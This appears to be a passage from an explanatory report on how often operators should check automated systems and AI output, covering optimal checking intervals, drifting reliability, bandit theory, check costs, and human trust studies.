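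### Noticing sooner

The simplest protection is a floor, a minimum rate of checking that applies however good the record is. If the operator of the 100,000-hour machine checks at least every 8 hours instead of every 32, the cost rises from 0.06 to 0.13 an hour while the machine is sound, but falls from 0.82 to 0.33 after the update. The floor lowers the average cost if the machine spends more than about one-eighth of its time in the worse state. An operator who expects an update like this once in twenty years, and expects to discover it within a year, should not use such a strict floor for this machine.

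The operator can also discount old evidence, for example by counting only failures in the last 1,000 hours. Four hundred hours after the update to the 1,000-hour machine, this gives an estimate of one failure in 94 hours, which is much closer to the truth than one in 520. But the estimate is poor in quiet times, because more than a third of 1,000-hour periods contain no failure, and an estimate of zero would lead the operator to stop checking. Discounting therefore works best with a floor.

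A change-detection test keeps the old estimate until the evidence against it is strong. For the same machine, the operator could treat two failures close together as a sign that the failure rate has jumped. The table shows how the result depends on how close together the failures must be.

| Two failures within | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 11 years | 9 days |
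| 60 hours | 2 years | 4 days |
| 200 hours | 7.5 months | 3 days |

Going from 10 hours to 60 saves five days, but going from 60 to 200 saves less than one day and more than triples the false alarms. If the operator responds to a false alarm by assuming a 25-fold rise, they check five times too often, and their loss is again 2.6 times the minimum until they correct the mistake.

When the operator knows about an update, looking more often straight afterwards takes little extra work. If one update in twenty causes the 25-fold rise, the average failure rate just after an update is 0.0022 per hour, and the operator should look every 2.1 hours instead of every 3.2. Each hour without a failure makes it less likely that the update caused the rise, and after 100 such hours the best interval is back to 3.0 hours. In total, the operator makes six or seven extra looks.

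This depends on somebody announcing the update. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, gives the example of a travel assistant that, after a silent update, starts to ignore an instruction to list non-stop flights first. No error message appears, and the problem goes on for weeks before anyone identifies the pattern. The guide recommends running a fixed set of test prompts continuously, not only before a release. These tests produce evidence without waiting for real jobs to go wrong, but they use computing time and can miss a change that affects only other kinds of request.

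### Why exploration keeps paying

The gambler who chooses between slot machines has the same problem if the machines' payouts drift. A machine that used to pay badly may have improved, but the gambler will find out only by playing it. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) calculated the gambler's loss as *regret*, the difference between the gambler's earnings and those of someone who always knows which machine currently pays best on average. Whittle's restless bandits change according to known probabilities, but this gambler knows only a limit, V, on how much the average payouts can move in total.

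With K machines and N pulls, the best possible policy has a worst-case regret that grows like

(K × V)^(1/3) × N^(2/3)

If payouts never change, regret grows only like √N, or like the logarithm of N when one machine is clearly better. Ignoring constants, when N is a million pulls, the logarithm is about 14, √N is 1,000 and N^(2/3) is 10,000.

The last figure comes from dividing the N pulls into batches of length B. At the start of each batch, one machine chosen at random becomes better than the others by about 1/√B per pull. This advantage is too small for the gambler to identify the machine reliably before the batch ends, and what they have learned is useless in the next batch. They lose about √B per batch, or N/√B in all, so the total loss grows as the batches get shorter. The limit V prevents the batches from being shorter than about N^(2/3), which makes the loss about N^(2/3).

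Besbes and colleagues also found a policy that comes close to this limit. It discards all its results at regular intervals, and between restarts it gives every machine some chance of a pull. For two machines, 40,000 pulls and enough drift for the average payout to swing three times between its lowest and highest values, the policy restarts every 627 pulls and always gives each machine at least a 1.8 percent chance of being next. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that resetting, counting only recent results and gradually discounting old ones can all achieve the slowest possible growth in worst-case regret.

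If payouts keep drifting at the same pace, V grows in proportion to N, and the best time between restarts stays the same however long the gambler plays. The gambler should still be trying the apparently worse machine after a million pulls. Similarly, occasional checks of a trusted machine remain worthwhile for an operator as long as the machine's reliability can change. The theory can't be used to work out how many checks to make, because it covers the worst case and leaves out constants.

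When reliability can change, a look may catch a fault and also shows whether the automation has got worse. An optimum calculated from a fixed failure rate leaves out the second benefit. That benefit may also help explain why people in the 1993 gauge experiment monitored better when reliability varied.

### How people adjust

When conditions change often, people should give recent results more weight, and in several laboratory studies they do. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, participants switched at random between two casinos, one with stable odds and one with volatile odds. In all three experiments, they learned faster from recent results in the volatile casino. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* reports a similar adjustment, but participants still chose the better option less often in a volatile setting (73 percent of the time) than in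 a stable one (82 percent).

*Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* found instead that adolescents and adults gave recent results less weight in the volatile setting and adapted by choosing more randomly, which also helps people discover changes. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the overall evidence equivocal. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* reports that people adapted imperfectly to different rates of change. People may also explore too little. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* reports that, in a task with drifting rewards, participants avoided the options they knew least about, although choosing them would have earned much more.

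The ship-classification experiments that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed are closer to monitoring, because the automated adviser's reliability changed without warning. In the model that fitted best overall, people keep a slow and a fast running estimate of reliability, and use the fast one only when the two differ widely. In one typical condition, each new case had a weight of about 3 percent in the slow estimate and 35 percent in the fast one, and people switched to the fast one when the gap reached about 30 percentage points. If the adviser's reliability fell from 95 to 55 percent, the slow estimate would take about 23 cases to fall halfway to the new level, and the fast one about two.

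With these numbers, if someone rates an adviser at 95 percent, one mistake lowers the fast estimate to 62 percent, which is just enough to make the person switch to it. After the next correct answer, the person returns to the slow estimate of about 92 percent and is almost as confident as before the mistake.

Operators may not notice smaller shifts in reliability. In one experiment, the adviser's reliability fell from 90 percent to 70, 50 or 30 percent for 40 cases and then recovered. Strickland and colleagues could identify a best-fitting model for most participants. Among these, a model with no learning fitted best for 47 percent of those who saw the drop to 70 percent, 26 percent of those who saw the drop to 50 percent and 4 percent of those who saw the drop to 30 percent. Yet even the smallest drop tripled the number of errors, which would justify about 70 percent more looks under the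 square-root formula.

People's monitoring can also rise briefly after a failure and then quickly fall back. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator with automation that let them watch videos. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Stated trust fell by about a third and took time to recover. In the group that experienced the failures early in the drive, drivers looked at the road more as soon as the car swerved, but the increase faded just as quickly. By the end of the drive, they were monitoring no more than at the beginning.

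Whether the drivers relaxed too soon depends on what caused the swerves. If the fault had cleared up, they were right to return to their old rate of checking. If the swerves meant that the failure rate had risen, they should have kept watching more closely. Nothing in the car showed them which was true. A swerve is hard to miss, so the experiment does not show how drivers would respond to a silent failure.

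On an earlier drive with heavy rain and slight swerves, drivers spent 27 percent of the time looking at the videos, down from 42 percent on an easier drive. This suggests people do monitor more when they can see that conditions have got worse. But everyone took the easier drive first, and Ebinger and colleagues had told the drivers that half their pay depended on how well they drove in the rain.

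Users of AI systems often see no sign that a system's reliability has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling people about an update helps repair their trust after failures.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people can learn about an AI adviser from its advice alone. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback,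 the model that had been right persuaded them 38 percent of the time, and the one that had been wrong 48 percent.

The study did not test whether people notice a decline, because each model's accuracy differed between groups but did not change during a session. Still, people who cannot tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong have little chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 99.8 to 95 percent. Jones and colleagues chose questions that most people find hard, however, and an operator who can judge the answers has a better chance. In the study, trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, which a person who never checks the answers does not get.

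A display could help an operator track changes in reliability. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes an interface that shows users how a chatbot's internal state shifts during a conversation, and reports that it helped people judge the chatbot's behaviour more accurately. One participant ignored the display when it flagged a sharp move away from empathy in the sixth exchange. The replies still sounded supportive, and the participant gave the chatbot the highest possible score for empathy.

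## What a check costs

In the square-root formula, the cost of a check, c, affects the best interval as much as the failure rate does. Most of the examples so far set c to 1. A real value is hard to find because looking at a display has no price, and most of the cost is the other work the operator would have done in that time.

### What a look uses up

Part of the time and effort of a check goes into movement. On a compact panel this part is small, and Baron and Kleinman allowed a tenth of a second for shifting the eyes between two displays. At a console 120 degrees wide the operator has to turn their head, and to check a pump in another building they have to walk. SEEV's effort term covers movement with a weight fitted to behaviour, not a time in seconds.

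Reading an instrument takes longer than moving the eyes to it. A look at a dial lasts about 0.4 seconds, while the fighter controllers' looks at their tote board averaged 3.2 seconds. The operator then has to find their place in the interrupted task. Someone who breaks off a calculation may need about half a minute to resume it, whether the look lasted two seconds or ten.

Thinking about a reading also takes mental effort, which people seem to treat as a cost in itself. *The computational cost of active information sampling before decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) argues that the usual cost-benefit theories of information gathering leave out this effort.

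The largest part is often the value of the work left undone, which economists call the *opportunity cost*. It multiplies the time that the other parts take:

c = (minutes taken, including finding one's place again) × (value of a minute) + effort

### A quiet hour and a busy one

How much an operator gives up by checking an instrument depends on what other work is waiting. An idle operator gives up nothing, but one with more work than time has to give up something useful for every check.

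Suppose an operator watches a silent machine and also answers requests, which arrive at random and vary in length. If the requests fill a share ρ of the operator's time, queueing theory gives the total waiting that a one-minute check adds, on average, as

ρ / (1 − ρ)² minutes

A check delays the requests already in the queue and those that arrive before the operator has caught up. Suppose the machine fails once in 1,000 hours, and an unnoticed failure does as much harm per hour as keeping 100 requests waiting.

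| Time taken by requests (percent) | Waiting added by a one-minute check (minutes) | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 49 minutes |
| 80 | 20 | 2.6 hours |
| 90 | 90 | 5.5 hours |

The machine is the same in every row, but the best interval between checks is nearly seven times as long for the busiest operator as for the least busy. If a busy spell at the 90 percent level lasts only an hour, the operator should usually check the machine just before it starts and again when it ends, so an observer who watched only that hour would see no checks.

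These figures assume that checks fall at arbitrary moments. The value of c is much lower for an operator who waits for a gap between requests, so checks should cluster in lulls. A busy operator can still be complacent. When c rises tenfold, the number of checks should fall by a factor of only about 3.2, so an operator who checks a tenth as often is checking too rarely.

### Experiments that set the price

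Experimenters can deliberately make it slower to look at an instrument. Fleetwood did so in 2005 in three experiments, each with five participants who watched four dials as Senders' first students had. According to Eisma and colleagues, Fleetwood imposed a delay whenever a participant asked to see a new dial. He also varied the points for detecting a needle that had gone out of bounds, and he made a dial flash. The average length of a look varied with all three changes, and with a dial's bandwidth and how often its needle crossed the threshold.

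A delay adds a known number of seconds to c, and an observer who has waited longer to reach a dial has reason to stay there longer. A delay can also force the observer to neglect something. Senders' four dials needed 2.4 looks a second, but if each look lasts 0.4 seconds and a delay adds another 0.5, an observer can make only 1.1. Each experiment had five people, so the results are suggestive at best, and Eisma and colleagues found it unclear how far they replicated Senders.

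Byrne and Kirlik (2004), in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, describe a similar experiment from a NASA project that Fleetwood had also worked on. They gave the dials different values and varied how well a dial's bandwidth predicted its alarms. Adding value and bandwidth predicted the division of looking time better than multiplying them. An additive rule, unlike the multiplied version of SEEV, predicts that operators will still look at a dial with no value if it keeps moving.

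Payment gives a cleaner measure of cost than delay. Juni, Gureckis and Maloney (2011), in *Adaptive cue combination in a visual estimation task*, asked eight people to touch a small invisible target on a screen. Participants could buy cues in the form of dots scattered at random around the target's centre, and each dot reduced the prize for a hit. The prize started at 40 points and fell by 2 per dot in one condition, and started at 60 and fell by 6 per dot in the other.

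If people average the dots perfectly, their chance of a hit after n dots has the form 1 − e^(−kn). With k = 0.18, this formula gives the optimal numbers of dots that Juni and colleagues calculated, seven and four.

| Dots bought | Chance of a hit (percent) | Expected points, 40 minus 2 per dot | Expected points, 60 minus 6 per dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 51 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
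| 5 | 59 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 66 | 18.5 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 72 | 18.6 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 76 | 18.3 | 9.2 |

The participants bought 8.04 dots on average in the first condition and 5.87 in the second. They were right to buy fewer when dots were more expensive, but they bought too many in both conditions, and the excess was larger when dots were expensive. They earned 14.06 points a trial, 76 percent of the possible 18.55. Based on the figures in the table, the extra dots account for only about 7 of the 24 percentage points they lost. The rest presumably came from aiming away from the centre of the dots and from varying the number of dots they bought from trial to trial.

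Juni, Gureckis and Maloney (2016) later qualified the result in *Information sampling behavior with explicit sampling costs*. They found that people bought about 1.5 too many cues per trial in one condition and made no significant error in the other. The scatter of the dots on the screen also affected when participants stopped, though an ideal observer who knew the usual scatter would ignore it.

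*Active information sampling in health and disease*, a review, concludes that whether people sample too much or too little depends on the task. In a 1966 experiment by Tversky and Edwards, people took eight or nine times as many observations as they needed. But people tend to stop too soon when they see a series of options and cannot go back to one they have rejected. The fact that Juni's participants sampled too many dots therefore doesn't show that a person watching a panel will check too often.

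### Checks that miss things

A check also differs from other checks in how much it finds. For a look that reveals an existing failure with probability p, the correction that Duncan applied to his inspector's samples gives

average delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

best interval = √(c / [λD × (1/p − 1/2)])

With p = 0.5, the average delay is three times as long as with a perfect check, and the best interval is shorter by a factor of √3. For the machine that fails once in 1,000 hours and loses 200 an hour, the best interval falls from 3.2 hours to 1.8.

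At the best interval, the total cost per hour is 2√(λD × c × (1/p − 1/2)). An operator choosing between two kinds of check should therefore pick the one with the smaller c × (1/p − 1/2), whatever the failure and loss rates. The table compares a recalculation by hand with a glance at a status light, which costs a twentieth as much.

| Check | c | p | c × (1/p − 1/2) | Best interval | Total cost per hour |
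|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation by hand | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 3.0 hours | 0.66 |
| Glance at a light | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 24 minutes | 0.24 |
| Glance at a worse light | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 10 minutes | 0.62 |
| Glance at a very poor light | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 7 minutes | 0.88 |

A glance that misses nine failures in ten is still slightly better here than the recalculation, because it is quick enough for the operator to repeat every ten minutes.

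Checking more often helps only if each check has a new chance of finding the failure, and a status light that fails to show a failure once will often fail to show it every time. At Three Mile Island, the light for the stuck valve showed whether the valve's control had power, not whether the valve was open. The operators could not have found out that the valve was open by checking the light more often.

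Suppose a light always shows 90 percent of failures and never shows the other 10 percent. The best policy is to glance at the light about every 45 minutes and recalculate every 10 hours. Together these checks cost about 0.33 an hour, roughly half as much as relying only on a perfect recalculation every 3.2 hours. Proof tests of safety systems do the same job as this recalculation.

Operators can often raise p, the chance that a check finds an existing failure, by spending longer on the check. In Lijo's model of checking AI drafts, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Suppose the same curve applies to an operator who repeatedly checks a silent machine, with κ at 5 minutes. If starting a check takes half a minute, the best length for each check is about 4 minutes, which finds 56 percent of existing failures. If starting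 takes up ten minutes, because the operator has to walk somewhere or loses their place in difficult work, the best length is about 11 minutes, which finds 88 percent. When each interruption takes up more time, operators should check less often and more thoroughly.

An operator can't make up for a poor check by repeating it if each item comes up for review only once. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and varies p and the length of a check separately. Raising the chance that an ordinary check succeeds from 50 to 80 percent let ordinary review bring all 27 jurisdictions below the target error rate. Changing the time spent on each AI warning from 5 minutes to 2.5 or 10 changed the cost of review but not which errors reviewers could correct. A real reviewer who halved the time per warning would probably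 miss more errors.

### Can any rate of looking be optimal?

Since c is hard to measure, researchers are tempted to infer it from what people do. The square-root formula turned round gives

c = λD × T² / 2

For the machine in the examples, any interval has a cost that would make it optimal:

| Interval the operator chose (hours) | Cost of a look that makes it optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 3.2 | 1 |
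| 10 | 10 |
| 32 | 100 |

An operator who checks every 32 hours could be complacent, or could be eutactic (checking at the optimal rate) and find each check very burdensome. Sheridan and Rouse's inferred parameters allow the same two explanations. If a researcher can always choose the second, no evidence could refute the claim that people check optimally, or a defence against a charge of complacency.

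Jones, Landin and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient visual information sampling develops late in childhood*, describe a debate in research on gambling. People who sample gambles before choosing one, like the students Hertwig and colleagues tested, usually stop after 15 or 20 draws. Some psychologists call this too few. Others reply that it may be the best number for someone who is bored or tired, and that nobody can calculate the optimum without a stated cost.

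Modellers also estimate these private costs directly. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* reports that the best-fitting model was one in which people found sampling itself costly or rewarding, although the experiment attached no cost to it. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* compares people with an optimal policy calculated under assumed sampling costs. These are reasonable ways to describe behaviour, but they can't establish that people sampled as they should have.

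One remedy is to measure c separately. An experimenter can time a check, including the time it takes to get back to work. They can also measure how much other tasks suffer when people check at a set rate, as Bagheri and Jamieson did in their metronome study. They can then judge whether the inferred figure is plausible. In the machine example, a cost of 100 means that one look is as bad as half an hour of unnoticed failure. That might be true if looking requires shutting down a production line, but hardly if it takes only a glance.

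The benefit of a look also needs measuring for each person. Jones and colleagues turned the dot task into a fishing game for 29 adults and 129 children and teenagers, in which a 20-point prize fell by one point per dot. In a separate task, they fixed the number of dots, recorded how often each person hit the target, and used this to calculate a personal optimum, so as not to mistake a child's poor aim for a poor decision. The youngest children still took too few dots, and performance reached the adult level in adolescence.

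Paying people fixes the part of c that the experimenter controls, but people may have other costs, such as tedium. These hidden costs can only make people buy too little. They may explain why the youngest children, who perhaps found buying dots dull, bought too few, but they make it harder to explain why Juni's participants bought too many. Likewise, in monitoring, a hidden cost can always explain why someone looked too seldom, but someone who looked too often must have enjoyed looking, disliked risk or misjudged the task.

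The strongest remedy is to test the predicted change in behaviour between two conditions, which a researcher can do without knowing c, provided that c is the same in both. If a machine's failure rate quadruples, for example, the operator should check twice as often whether c is 1 or 100, because c cancels out of the comparison.

Varying the price by known amounts also limits what hidden costs can explain. *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment* reports that healthy people correctly bought fewer samples as the price rose, but still bought too many when samples were expensive and too few when they were cheap. A constant private cost of sampling would make people buy too few at both prices, and a constant pleasure in sampling would make them buy too many at both. Neither fits the results, so these people were not responding optimally to the price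 plus a fixed private cost or pleasure.

### Checking an AI system's work

Looking at a dial takes little effort compared with the work it protects, but properly checking a report, legal brief or program written by an AI model often takes considerable effort, because it can mean repeating much of the work.

*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from real jobs, estimates the savings when experts review a model's output, try again if it is unsatisfactory, and do the job themselves if it still is. According to Lijo, an expert needed 404 minutes to do one of these tasks unaided and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Even with a perfect model, an expert who reviews everything would therefore be less than four times as fast. GPT-5, a 2025 model, made experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast once they had redone the failed work.

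Suppose that 5 percent of a newer model's outputs are unusable, and that a reviewer who finds one redoes the task from the beginning. Given these times, a perfect review is worthwhile only if using a bad output would be worse than losing about 43 hours of work. If the reviewer notices only half of the bad outputs, the threshold rises to about 79 hours. If a review took as long as the task, the expert would do better to skip the AI or use its work unchecked.

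Lijo's model gives a further reason to make checking cheaper. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, an error that slips through costs M minutes, and fixing one that the checker finds costs R. After V minutes of checking, the chance that an error remains undiscovered is q × e^(−V/κ). The next minute finds it with a probability of about 1/κ times that, and saves M − R. The checker should stop when this expected saving has fallen to one minute, which happens when

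chance of an undiscovered error = κ / (M − R)

Under optimal checking, the share of drafts left with an error does not depend on the AI's error rate q. With κ at 5 minutes, M at 600 and R at 10, a person who checks optimally leaves an error in 0.85 percent of drafts, whether the AI went wrong in 2 percent of drafts or 20. A better model saves this person time but does not improve the finished work until its error rate is below 0.85 percent. Halving κ halves the errors that get through and, for a model that errs in 10 percent of drafts, cuts checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. Lijo notes that the result is only approximate if the checker stops at the first error.

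For a task with many steps, the person also has to decide how often to interrupt the AI. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that seven of eight people disliked checking only at the end, when one early mistake could have ruined everything after it. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself". In the main study, 48 people supervised agents that paused for confirmation at points chosen to minimise the expected total time. The pauses shortened tasks by 13.54 percent compared with checking at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

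The square-root formula gives a rough estimate of the best interval between checks. Suppose each step takes 20 seconds and goes wrong 3 percent of the time, stopping to check takes 30 seconds, and the agent has to redo everything from the mistake onwards. The best interval is then √(2 × 30 / (0.03 × 20)), or 10 steps. If the person also has to read a record of every step, the reading adds the same time per step however often they stop, so it doesn't change the interval. Agents have become much more reliable since 2025, and one that went wrong a tenth as often would need a check only about every 32 steps.

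People's own accounts suggest that the effort of checking strongly affects whether they do it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some survey respondents said that they used AI to be quick and that checking was an extra step. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 11 percent of participants never verified an AI model's answers, while 25 percent decided based on the consequences a mistake would have for them, which is the right quantity to weigh. Others checked only when an answer looked wrong, which saves effort but has a very low p for errors that look plausible.

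Changes to a display can also affect how often people check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could click on links to verify an AI model's answers. One way of marking the model's uncertainty made them less likely to click, and some felt that the AI had already summarised everything important. This saved them pointless checks if the marks reliably pick out mistakes, but otherwise they replaced a real check with an unreliable indicator.

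Checking is also harder in some places than in others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists intermittent internet connections, paywalls, scarce local reference sources and expensive mobile data among the things that make answers slower and harder to verify. In Lijo's model, someone who needs ten minutes instead of five to find an error should let errors through in twice as many drafts, 1.7 percent instead of 0.85, even with the same AI and equal care.
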